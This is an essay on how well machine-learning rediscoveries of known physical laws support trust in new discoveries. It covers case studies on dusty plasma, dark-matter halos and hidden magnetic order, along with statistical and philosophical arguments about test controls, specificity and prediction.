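| Remove one assumption | Withhold the units of G | The program no longer finds the inverse square |
| Add irrelevant variables | Add a column for some speed v | The program finds the law less often |
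| Change the true law | Make the force fall as 1/r^1.5, but leave the stated units of G alone | The program still returns 1/r², or nothing |
| Remove the law | Shuffle the forces among the rows | The program still returns a formula with 1/r² |

The extra speed matters because Gm₁/(rv²) has no units, so the unknown function f could depend on it as well as on m₂/m₁. Through this quantity, f could vary with distance in any way. The units had fixed the exponent only because someone had already ruled out all other variables as irrelevant.

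Researchers have run each of these four controls, but rarely all of them on one method. Li and colleagues removed an assumption from SciNet, Matsubara and colleagues added useless columns to the Feynman problems, and Liu and Tegmark changed the exponent in the law of gravity for AI Poincaré. Morishita and Todo's randomized-gauge test disguised the order parameter instead of changing the law.

Ha and Jeong's random numbers follow no law. Iten and colleagues ran a subtler test on simulated qubits, the basic units of quantum computers. Describing the state of one qubit takes two numbers, and describing the state of a pair takes six. SciNet's errors fell as middle neurons were added, up to those numbers. When the researchers supplied sets of measurements that could not fully determine the state, the errors stayed high however many neurons they allowed, a sign that information was missing.

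Removing assumptions one at a time can mislead when two of them provide the same help. The Copernicus test came out the same without the rule about constants, but the simulated planets still moved steadily, so the result doesn't show whether steady motion was essential. Testing that would require dropping the rule and using elliptical orbits in the same run.

### Background knowledge and hindsight

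These controls show how much an assumption contributed, but not whether it was fair to use. A reasonable standard is that an assumption is fair if someone who did not know the law could have made it for the same reason.

Supplying the distance between two bodies to a search for a force law passes easily, because someone could choose that variable without knowing the law. SciNet's rule about constants also does fairly well, since ancient astronomers tried to explain the heavens with steady circular motions, and Copernicus disliked parts of Ptolemy's model for breaking that principle. The units of G and the column for eccentricity fail, since both exist only because somebody had found the law. Flipping a sign in Eureqa's score to look for Lagrangians also fails.

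Other choices are reasonable in themselves, but researchers may have picked them over equally reasonable alternatives because they already knew the law. For example, many context lengths would have been reasonable for the orbit transformers, but Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation.

The easiest protection is to make such choices before looking for the familiar answer, using only measures that would exist for an unknown law, such as prediction error on new data. Iten and colleagues state that they did not select their examples according to whether SciNet worked, an assurance most papers don't give. It does not cover the training settings, which differed across the Copernicus network's five training phases. If they had fixed those settings by prediction error alone before plotting the stored numbers against the heliocentric angles,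 knowing about Copernicus could not have influenced when they stopped.

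## Rediscovery methods applied to open questions

A few groups have tested a method on known physics and then used it to make a new claim about a system nobody fully understands. The most carefully checked claim below comes from physicists at Emory University, who studied dusty plasma, an ionized gas with small particles floating in it.

### Unequal forces in a dusty plasma

In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023; final version in *PNAS*, 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre wide in argon plasma. Each sphere picks up a negative charge of roughly 10,000 electrons, so the spheres repel one another, and the plasma between them screens (weakens) the repulsion at a distance. Positive ions also stream down past the spheres and gather below each one in a positively charged region called an ion wake. The wake of a higher sphere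 affects a lower one much more than the reverse, so the forces between the two can be non-reciprocal, meaning not equal and opposite. The ions carry off the missing momentum. Lemos and colleagues' network for the solar system could not have represented these forces, because it had Newton's third law built in.

The Emory team ran five experiments, each with 9 to 18 spheres. They swept a sheet of laser light through the plasma to record every sphere's three-dimensional position 200 times a second. A magnet inside the electrode below stirred the ions and kept the spheres circulating. Fewer than about nine spheres tended to settle into a rotating crystal, which gives little information about how the force varies with distance.

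Their model assumes that a sphere's horizontal acceleration is

(sum of pushes and pulls from the other spheres) + (force from the surroundings) − γ × (velocity),

where γ measures the drag of the gas. A separate neural network computes each part:

- The interaction network receives the horizontal distance between two spheres, their heights and a size label for each.
- The environment network receives one sphere's position and size label.
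- The drag network receives only the size label.

Yu and colleagues did not know the mass of each sphere, so they used its average height as the size label, since heavier spheres float lower. They left out vertical forces, which are about 100 times stronger and would have required faster recording.

Calculating accelerations from measured positions amplifies tracking errors. To avoid this, they multiplied both sides of the equation by a smooth function that falls to zero at the ends of a 0.08-second window, then integrated over that window. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from the measured positions to the smooth function, whose derivatives are known exactly.

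R² was between 0.991 and 0.996 on stretches of the recordings held out from training, so the typical error was 6% to 9% of the typical acceleration. Yu and colleagues point out that this score tests only the sum of the three parts. One network could overestimate a force while another cancelled the error.

The interaction network reproduced what theorists expected of the wakes. When one of two nearly identical spheres was 0.15 mm higher than the other, the force on the upper sphere was about twice the force on the lower one at the shortest distances. With a height difference of 0.3 mm, the lower sphere was attracted to the upper one. At equal heights the two forces matched, but the design nearly guaranteed this, because swapping the spheres barely changed the network's inputs. A pair of different sizes gives better evidence of equal forces. Their accelerations varied with distance in the same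 way, and multiplying one by 2.6, the ratio of the masses, made the curves coincide.

### Two estimates of each mass

To check whether the model had separated the forces correctly, Yu and colleagues estimated each sphere's mass in two ways. One estimate comes from drag. For these spheres in argon, an established formula gives γ = 12.2P/d, where P is the pressure in pascals and d is the diameter in micrometres. At 1 pascal, a γ of 0.95 per second implies a diameter of 12.8 micrometres, and the density of the plastic then gives a mass of about 1.66 nanograms.

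The other estimate comes from the repulsion between spheres at the same height. They fitted the interaction network's output with the standard formula for a screened electric force,

m × (acceleration) = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ),

where ρ is the horizontal distance, A is proportional to the product of the two charges, and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the force fades.

The two sets of masses agreed closely in all five experiments. The comparison is a demanding check because mass depends on the cube of the diameter, so a 10% error in γ would change the drag estimate by about 30%. It also doesn't require knowing the correct force law.

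The estimates are not completely independent, though, because both networks receive the same size label, which makes it easier for them to rank the spheres in the same order. The repulsion also does not determine the overall scale of the masses, since quartering every mass and halving every charge would leave the accelerations unchanged. Yu and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the average mass for the largest type of sphere to the manufacturer's figure of 1.65 nanograms. The repulsion estimate therefore tests the ratios between masses, and only the drag estimate tests their absolute size.

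### The assumptions that the measurements dispute

Theorists usually treat a sphere in a plasma as a small capacitor. In that model, every sphere at a given height should reach the same voltage, so its charge should be proportional to its diameter and therefore to the cube root of its mass. Yu and colleagues instead found that charge varies as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the experiment. A sphere with four times the mass of another would have 1.6 times its charge under the cube-root rule and three times its charge with a power of 0.80.

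The power rose with gas pressure. Collisions between ions and gas atoms become more common at higher pressure, but in theory they should lower the power to below one third, so they don't explain the result. Yu and colleagues leave it unexplained. The trend is based on only three pressures (0.75, 1 and 1.2 pascals), and the experiments also differed in the number of spheres and the plasma conditions, so something other than pressure may be responsible.

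Yu and colleagues also dispute the assumption that the screening length, λ, depends only on the plasma. They found that λ was longer for larger spheres and varied by almost a factor of three between pairs. Earlier experiments on vibrating particles had reported the same tendency. But Yu and colleagues warn that λ may partly reflect the wakes, because the fitted formula has no term for them.

Their best safeguard was a simulation built on the assumptions they dispute. They simulated 15 spheres with wakes, charges that followed the cube-root rule and a single screening length of 0.8 mm, then added realistic tracking errors and ran the whole procedure. It returned a power of 0.31 and screening lengths between 0.48 and 0.52 mm. The method therefore underestimated the screening length by more than a third, but it did not falsely produce a strong dependence on size or a power near 0.80.

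This is a test of specificity, which most known-answer tests lack. But it used only one simulation, in which every wake had the same strength relative to its sphere's charge and was the same distance below the sphere. If real wakes vary with sphere size, the screening length could appear to vary with it too.

The same laboratory had tested simpler versions. Yu and Burton's *Infer dynamics in experimental dusty plasma trajectories by machine learning* reports a check of the inferred forces on a single particle, made by disturbing the particle mechanically. In a conference abstract, Yu, Burton and colleagues reported that the model fails in some regimes, where the force between two particles depends on the others around them.

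eScienceCommons' *AI reveals new physics in dusty plasma* (2025), a text from the university, presents the work as one of "relatively few instances" of AI discovering new physical laws. "Laws" is generous. The networks output forces, and the formula that Yu and colleagues fitted to them was an old one that left visible systematic errors. What is new is the measured departure from two common assumptions.

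To confirm the charge result, another laboratory would need to measure the charges again, preferably by a different method. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (Howe, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reviews machine learning in this field and describes neural networks that learned non-reciprocal forces among up to 18 particles. Its review mentions no independent check of the charge result.

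### A formula for the density around dark-matter halos

The dark-matter case began with a more familiar known-answer test. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated particles that interacted through known forces and trained graph networks to predict their accelerations. For each pair of particles, the network computed a "message", a list of up to 100 numbers that need not be a force. The researchers added a penalty that pushed unneeded numbers toward zero.

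With the penalty, the main numbers in the message matched weighted sums of the true force components with an R² of at least 0.977 for springs and for forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r². Without it, R² never exceeded 0.04. Eureqa was then run on the messages and recovered many of the simulated laws. But for electric charges, the penalized network's messages had an R² below 0.01. Limiting the message to two or three numbers, to match the simulation's dimensions, raised this to about 0.95 or more.

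They then applied the penalized network to a problem with no known exact formula, which was to predict the overdensity δ around each halo, or clump of dark matter, from the halos nearby. Overdensity is the excess over the average density, divided by the average, so δ = 1 means twice the average. They used 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe.

For comparison, Cranmer and colleagues used a hand-designed formula:

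δ = C₁ + (C₂ + C₃M) × (total mass of the other halos within 20 distance units),

where M is the halo's own mass, one distance unit is about 3 million light years, and the Cs are fitted constants. Symbolic regression on the network gave

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇),

where Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbouring halo. In this formula a neighbour's influence fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at 20 units.

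The average error fell from 0.121 with the formula designed by scientists to 0.0882 with the new one. Cranmer and colleagues call this "quite surprising", but it is less surprising given that the new formula has seven fitted constants, the hand-designed one has three, and they chose the hand-designed formula's 20-unit cutoff themselves. A hand-designed formula with a smooth cutoff would have been a fairer comparison. When they withheld the masses, the search returned a similar formula based on the halos' speeds, but its error of 0.120 was barely lower than the hand-designed formula's.

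Their stronger evidence comes from denser regions. They removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula of the same form. They fitted its constants without the dense halos, then tested both the network and the formula on them:

| | Error on the training halos | Error on the dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

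A formula that merely copied the network's behavior would probably have failed too. Lemos and colleagues later saw something similar when their equation predicted orbits better than the network it was extracted from.

The formula agrees with a known relationship between a halo's mass and its surroundings, but Cranmer and colleagues found its other features "less clear" and left their interpretation to a later study. They also used only one simulation, at the present day. Testing the formula on other simulations from the same collection would have been an easy next step. Even if it passed, it would still need testing on real galaxies. *Modeling assembly bias with machine learning and symbolic regression* (2020) cites the paper, but a citation doesn't show that the formula was confirmed.

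### Hidden order in magnets

Some magnetic materials have order that does not show up in their magnetization. Suppose half the spins point straight up and half straight down, in no particular pattern. Their average is zero, as it is when spins point in random directions. But the average of the squared vertical component is 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. Averaging products of two spin components therefore reveals order that averaging single components does not, and more complicated orders require products of more components.

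In *Probing hidden spin order with interpretable machine learning*, Greitemann, Liu and Pollet (2018) developed a method that looks for order parameters made of products of spin components. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two classes, to separate ordered snapshots from disordered ones. Its inputs were averages of products of n spin components, and the researchers increased n from a small value until the classifier worked. For a tetrahedral order, n = 1 and n = 2 gave only noise, and the order appeared at n = 3. The classifier's coefficients then showed which products made up the order parameter.

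The hardest case was an order with the symmetry of an icosahedron, which needed products of six components. Its order parameter contains the golden ratio, 1.61803, and the coefficients gave 1.61784. The method also tolerated poor labels. Greitemann and colleagues could misplace the temperature dividing the two classes by about 40% and still recover the tetrahedral order with little error. This tolerance would help with a material whose transition temperature is unknown.

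They write that the method requires no prior knowledge of whether an order exists or what type it is. However, it assumes that products of a few nearby spins can express the order. All their snapshots came from a model in which they had set the order themselves, so the study tests the method on a known answer, although its title might suggest a search for something unknown.

The follow-up work came closer to addressing an open question but did not clearly do so. Greitemann, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of emergent constraints and hidden order in frustrated magnets*, applied the method to a model with several competing phases. They say that it distinguishes a hidden nematic phase (one with a preferred axis but no net magnetization) from several spin liquids, which have no conventional order, and present the search for new orders as future work. *Inferring Hidden Symmetries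 of Exotic Magnets from Detecting Explicit Order Parameters* (2020) reports that the machine "correctly identifies" the hidden symmetries of another model, which implies that they were already known. Both studies used theoretical models of magnets, so confirming a new order in a real material would require measurements.

### Where the support for the new claims came from

The dusty-plasma and dark-matter studies can be compared by the evidence offered for each:

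| Evidence | Charge and screening in dusty plasma | Dark-matter formula |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier known-answer test | Simulated plasma that obeys the disputed assumptions | Simulated particles with known forces |
| Internal consistency | Two estimates of each mass | Same form of equation after removing the dense halos |
| Held-out data | Other parts of the same recordings | Denser halos than any in training |
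| Derivation from theory | None; conflicts with the standard theory | None; partly matches a known relationship |
| Experiments | Five, all in one laboratory | None; one simulation |

The known-answer test contributed much more to the plasma study than to the halo study. Yu and colleagues simulated the same kind of system, with the same sort of errors but without the new effect, to check whether their method would report it anyway. Cranmer and colleagues' force laws are only loosely related to the halo problem, which involves no motion and in which nobody knew how many numbers a message should contain. Their result for electric charges shows that the penalty they used on the halos can fail to produce a readable message. The case for their halo formula depends almost entirely on the dense halos.

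Agreement between the two mass estimates supports the charge result less directly. It shows the model can separate drag from repulsion, but the charges also depend on the fitted formula being right at short distances. A separate measurement of charge would test the formula there. Neither new claim has the kind of support that Kepler's laws gained when Newton derived them from a more general theory.

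Two new claims are far too few to estimate how often a method that passes known-answer tests goes on to find something true. The published record probably also looks better than it should, because researchers who rediscover Newton's law and then find nothing in an unfamiliar data set can publish only the rediscovery. False discoveries also become likely when many groups try. If twenty groups each had a 5% chance of finding a convincing but false formula, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. A false formula that nobody retests would never appear as a failure or a withdrawn claim.

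It would help if researchers announced an open question before trying to answer it. Howe and colleagues have come close to this. They used simulated pairs of dust particles with a known repulsion to test a method that builds an equation from a list of candidate terms. They name experimental data as the next application, including data from a dusty-plasma experiment on the International Space Station. An existing formula for the force has predicted the particles' arrangement less accurately in that experiment than in an earlier one. If the method finds nothing useful and they publish that result, other researchers will be able to count it.

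## What a pass or a failure says about unknown laws

With so few new claims to count, trust in a discovery method still depends mostly on its record with known laws. The value of that record depends on how often a bad method would have passed the same tests, which researchers seldom measure.

### How far one pass should move an opinion

Call a method sound if it can find laws of a certain kind without help from anyone who already knows them. An unsound method may still pass a known-answer test when leakage supplies what the method lacks. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

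P(sound, given a pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)u),

where p is the probability before the test that the method is sound, s is the share of sound methods that pass, and u is the share of unsound methods that pass.

Suppose a method is as likely to be sound as unsound (p = 0.5), and sound methods pass 90% of the time (s = 0.9). If leakage lets unsound methods pass 80% of the time (u = 0.8), a pass raises the probability that the method is sound only to 0.45/0.85 = 0.53. If controls cut u to 0.1, a pass raises it to 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. To calculate the probability after a failure, replace s and u with 1 − s and 1 − u.

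| Unsound methods that pass | P(sound) after a pass | P(sound) after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has a collection of methods known to be unsound on which to measure u.

On the leaky test, nearly every method passes, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while a failure halves them. With good controls, a pass multiplies the odds by nine and a failure divides them by nine. Failures are therefore more informative than passes on leaky tests, but not on known-answer tests in general.

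Nineteen independent passes on the leaky test would provide as much evidence as one pass on the controlled test. In practice the passes would not be independent, because a network with Newton's third law built in has the same help on every planetary system. Passing on a second system therefore adds very little evidence.

### Whether the method already had the answer

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question: whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it, which they call accommodation. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines two people and a coin. One watches 99 tosses, lists the results, and predicts heads for the hundredth. The other writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. When Maher asked people how likely each prediction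 for the last toss was to be right, they said about one half for the first person and near one for the second. Only the second person's list is evidence of a reliable way of predicting the tosses, even though both lists match the same 99 results.

Maher finds the same reasoning in the history of chemistry. Dmitri Mendeleyev's 1871 periodic table covered 62 elements and predicted three more. Chemists were sceptical until somebody discovered the first of the three, and then became much more confident about the other two. The successful prediction was good evidence for Mendeleyev's method of looking for patterns, whereas going from 62 elements to 63 can't explain the change in confidence.

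A researcher who adjusts a program until it outputs Newton's law is like the person reading back the 99 tosses. The output is correct, but we learn little from it about the next law.

Rediscovering the law Newton published in 1687 could still count as a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a criterion called use-novelty, under which evidence counts as new for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, however old it is. Astronomers knew about the turning of Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but on one account Einstein did not use it in constructing the theory. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues against Maher that whether the theory or the evidence came first has no scientific significance. If so, a rediscovery can be as good as a prediction, provided that nobody used the law in designing or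 tuning the method. The 20 harder equations that Udrescu and Tegmark chose after fixing AI Feynman's settings come much closer to meeting this condition than the 100 on which they had tuned it.

Evidence used to build a theory can still support it. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Colin Howson, someone draws tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and estimates the share that are black. If 300 of 1,000 draws are black, the data strongly support the estimate of 30% even though they produced it, because only one number was unknown. The case of Lemos and colleagues' network is similar. Once Newton's mechanics is assumed, planetary accelerations are good evidence for the exponent in the law of gravity.

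Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks who deserves the credit in such a case. Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted smooth curves to the planet's position in the sky and never produced an orbit. The other could only choose among ellipses around the Sun that obey Kepler's area law, and it found an eccentricity of 0.096 (the modern value is about 0.093) and a period of 687.05 days. Freeborn points out that Kepler also worked within a limited set of geometrical ideas, so if those ideas are correct, the second system achieved something real. When the law is unknown, we may not know whether the ideas built into the system are correct. The test supports the two fitted numbers, but it gives no evidence that the system could have come up with the ellipse.

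### Calibrating an instrument whose target is unknown

Physicists routinely test new instruments on things they already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), by Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perovic, gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its wavelengths. Physicists have more reason to believe what it shows for other substances if it reproduces the Balmer series, a well-known set of lines in hydrogen's spectrum, and good reason to distrust it if it does not.

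The sociologist Harry Collins argued that testing an instrument on a known signal can't settle hard cases. As *The experimenters' regress* (Godin and Gingras, 2002) summarizes the problem, only good instruments produce facts, but people can recognize a good instrument only by the facts it produces. Collins's main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, which six other experiments failed to confirm. Nobody had detected such waves before, so there was no known signal on which to test a detector. Weber's critics instead put acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors as a surrogate. They could find the pulses with their own analysis but not with Weber's.

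Collins held that a surrogate signal gives no independent reason to trust the apparatus, because a detector might respond to an acoustic pulse but not to a gravitational wave. Franklin replied that calibration is one of several good reasons to trust an apparatus. Weber had suggested that real waves might produce longer pulses than expected, and his critics searched for those too. They also exchanged data and programs, and found an error in Weber's program that had created false coincidences. Perovic later discussed the dispute in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017).

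Franklin seems right about Weber, but the surrogate is less of a problem in most experiments than it was in Weber's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* acknowledge. The notes also describe a case in which the regress did not arise. A physicist named Harrison had great trouble building a type of laser that others had already built, but everyone agreed on what would count as success because a working one could vaporize concrete. An extracted law can sometimes meet a similarly clear standard. If it correctly predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet, people don't need to agree on whether the extraction method was good.

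In tests of law extraction, Newton's law serves as a surrogate for the unknown laws that the method is meant to find. A spectrometer calibrated on hydrogen's lines is an imperfect comparison. If it places those lines correctly, it will probably place an unknown line between them correctly too, because the same optics handle both. Laws aren't ordered on a scale like wavelength, so nobody can say that an unknown law lies between two that the method has already found.

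One success on a known law can't show whether a network has learned a general principle or works only on some inputs. According to Freeborn, neural networks' understanding tends to be "fractured", meaning that they are reliable in separate patches without a common principle. Freeborn cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked for nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Not every network fails this way. Freeborn trained a transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 60% of the possible pairs, and after long training it was almost always right on the rest.

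Calibration also can't reveal what a design excludes. Franklin and Perovic describe an experiment that looked for weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, but originally recorded an event only if it produced a muon. Neutral currents don't produce one, so the experiment would have missed them all while working perfectly on known interactions. Similarly, the graph network that recovered Newton's gravity can't detect forces that are not equal and opposite, and no test on planets could reveal this limitation.

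### Why most rediscoveries measure sensitivity

Every case in a test made from textbook laws has a law to find, so the test measures sensitivity. Measuring specificity requires data known to contain no law, and such data are harder to find. Random numbers are too easy to reject, while more realistic data usually contain some regularity, and people can disagree about whether it counts as a law.

The chance that a formula from an unfamiliar system is right depends heavily on the method's specificity. Suppose that one data set in ten contains a law within the method's reach, and that the method finds 90% of those laws.

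| Specificity | Chance that a returned formula is right |
|---|---|
| 0% (the method always returns something) | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 91% |

These inputs are also illustrative. Sensitivity is the same in every row, so knowing it exactly would still leave the answer anywhere from 9% to 91%. The true chances would be slightly lower, because the method may also return a wrong formula when a law exists.

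In the 1960s, particle physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs. At first they accepted a bump of three standard deviations, which has a 0.27% probability of appearing by chance at any one place on a graph. But they plotted so many graphs that chance bumps of this size became likely, so they raised the threshold to four, which has a probability of 0.0064%. A formula search runs a similar risk of false alarms, because it may try a hundred million candidates on one data set. Penalizing long formulas offsets some of the risk, but only running the search on data that follows no law can show whether the penalty is enough.

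Vafa and colleagues included a control of this kind for Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an eight-by-eight board. They trained networks on the moves of many games and used the inductive bias probe to test whether the networks extrapolated according to the position on the board. They also ran the probe on networks that started from random weights and had not been trained on any games.

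| Transformer | Same output for the same board | Different outputs for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Never trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The transformer that was not trained on the game did at least as well on both scores (where 1 is perfect). The probe's small data sets may have been enough to teach that transformer something useful, such as which moves had occurred. Whatever the reason, a score of 0.7 on this test is not evidence that a transformer learned the board from playing, though someone who tested only the trained one could easily have thought it was.

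### Ten passes out of ten

Ten passes without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 26%. If a method fails on a fraction f of laws, the probability of ten passes in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰, which equals 5% when f is about 0.26. Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 straight passes. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A method that correctly returned nothing for ten data sets without a law could still have a false-alarm rate of 26%. At that rate, and with the other inputs from the specificity table, only 28% of the formulas it returned would be right.

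This calculation also assumes that the ten laws are a random sample of the laws the method will later be used to find. But known laws are the ones people have managed to find, mostly without computers. Many of them are short, which may be because nature is simple or because short laws are the easiest to find. If ease of discovery is the main reason, the remaining laws will tend to be longer, and success on the Feynman equations will overstate a program's chances of finding them.

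Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or the use of symmetry principles. They list AI examples of the first two and put a question mark under the third. A program that looks for formulas in mass, distance and force can't return the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, however well it does on Newton's law. But many open questions are about ordinary equations. The relationship between a dust particle's charge and its mass is as simple as most in a textbook, so a program's record on known laws is much more relevant there.

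The variables may be unfamiliar too, which is a problem for tests that need a candidate in advance. Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both acknowledge this limitation in their own tests. One partial solution is to test several candidates. Vafa and colleagues suspected that their Othello networks, like the ones for the line of squares, tracked only the legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal moves. This is encouraging because the test could detect that the networks followed something other than the textbook answer. But people still had to think of legal moves as a candidate, and Vafa and colleagues leave constructing candidates automatically to future work.

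Someone rediscovering a law also knows when to stop looking for errors. Franklin and Perovic describe how Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, the gyromagnetic ratio, and stopped looking for errors when they got the value of 1 that their theory predicted. Later experiments put it close to 2, so the expected answer had led them to stop too early. With an unknown law, researchers may have no expected answer and need another reason to stop.

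Compression offers one. Freeborn uses a standard criterion, under which a hypothesis has captured a real pattern only if

(length of the hypothesis) + (length of the data, given the hypothesis) < (length of the data alone).

Suppose a table of 1,000 measurements takes 20 bits per entry, or 20,000 bits in total. If a formula takes 100 bits to write down and leaves errors that take 5 bits each, the total falls to 5,100 bits, so the formula captures a regularity in the data. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right law. But Freeborn warns that a system can compress data by using a coincidence that holds only in that sample, so the formula still has to work on new data.

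### Where a failure comes from

A failure looks more decisive than a pass, but it has its own ambiguity. A prediction never follows from a hypothesis alone. It also depends on background assumptions, so when the prediction fails, logic doesn't determine whether the hypothesis or an assumption is at fault. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. When a method fails to return Newton's law from a trained network, the fault may be in the network, in the extraction step or in the data. Running the same search on different inputs can separate them:

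| Input to the formula search | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Forces calculated from the true law | The search can't find the law |
| Forces from an oracle that knows the law but sees only the network's data | The data lack something, such as the masses |
| Forces predicted by the network | If the other two runs succeeded, the network or its fine-tuning is at fault |

Vafa and colleagues' oracle received the true masses, so its success rules out the search as the cause of failure, but doesn't rule out the data. Nobody can build either oracle for an unknown law. Researchers can still add a known effect to realistic data, as Weber's critics did, and check whether the method finds an effect of that size.

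The failure column of the first table supports Liu and colleagues' view that failing on simple known laws undermines trust in a network, but only if sound methods usually pass, which may not be true of a particular test. If unsuitable settings meant that only 30% of sound methods passed, compared with 10% of unsound ones, a failure would lower the probability that the method is sound only from 0.50 to 0.44.

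Liu and colleagues' experiments with the number of past positions suggest that settings mattered a lot, so the earlier failure doesn't show that transformers in general would fail. Most of Qin and Simon's subjects failed such a test too, even though people can discover laws.

However, Liu and colleagues found the setting that worked, two past positions, because they knew the form of Newton's equation. Researchers facing an unknown law need a method that works with the settings they would choose without such knowledge. By that standard the failure counts, but only against using these networks to find laws. A network that never finds a force can still be extremely useful for prediction, as AlphaFold has been for the shapes of proteins.

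### Whether to rely on rediscovery at all

Supporters of rediscovery tests can argue that there is no better way to start. People test every instrument on familiar cases before trusting it, and they have no reason to spend months checking the output of a method that has never returned a correct law. Physical laws also have a lot in common. Coulomb's law for electric charges has the same form as Newton's law of gravitation, and the same symmetries recur across physics, so a bias that helped a method find one law may also help it find the next. There is a little direct evidence that known-answer tests predict later performance. Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better probe scores on Othello also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more tiles. However, those tasks all depended on the same board, so this was a short step compared with moving to an unknown law.

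The case against counting past rediscoveries in a new formula's favor starts from an old objection to giving predictions special credit. John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis is supported by prior knowledge and by the data that agree with it, and that it makes no difference when someone proposed it. Philosophers still disagree considerably about the value of successful predictions, as Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field*. If Keynes was right, researchers should judge a new formula on its own evidence and not on the history of the program that produced it. A record of assisted rediscoveries could even do harm by making people less careful about checking.

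Where a new experiment is possible, the critics have the stronger case, because the experiment contributes more evidence than the method's record, though the record also matters. For example, a formula from a method with a specificity of 50% might have a 17% chance of being right. If it passes a new experiment that 95% of correct formulas and only 5% of wrong ones would pass, that chance rises to 79%. A formula from the more specific method might start at 50%, and passing the same experiment would raise it to 95%.

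Researchers can't run new experiments on some systems, such as the dark matter around a galaxy. They must rely on other observations and, more than elsewhere, on the method's record in earlier tests. In those cases it matters most that the known laws in the tests resemble the unknown one, and that the tests include data with no law to find.
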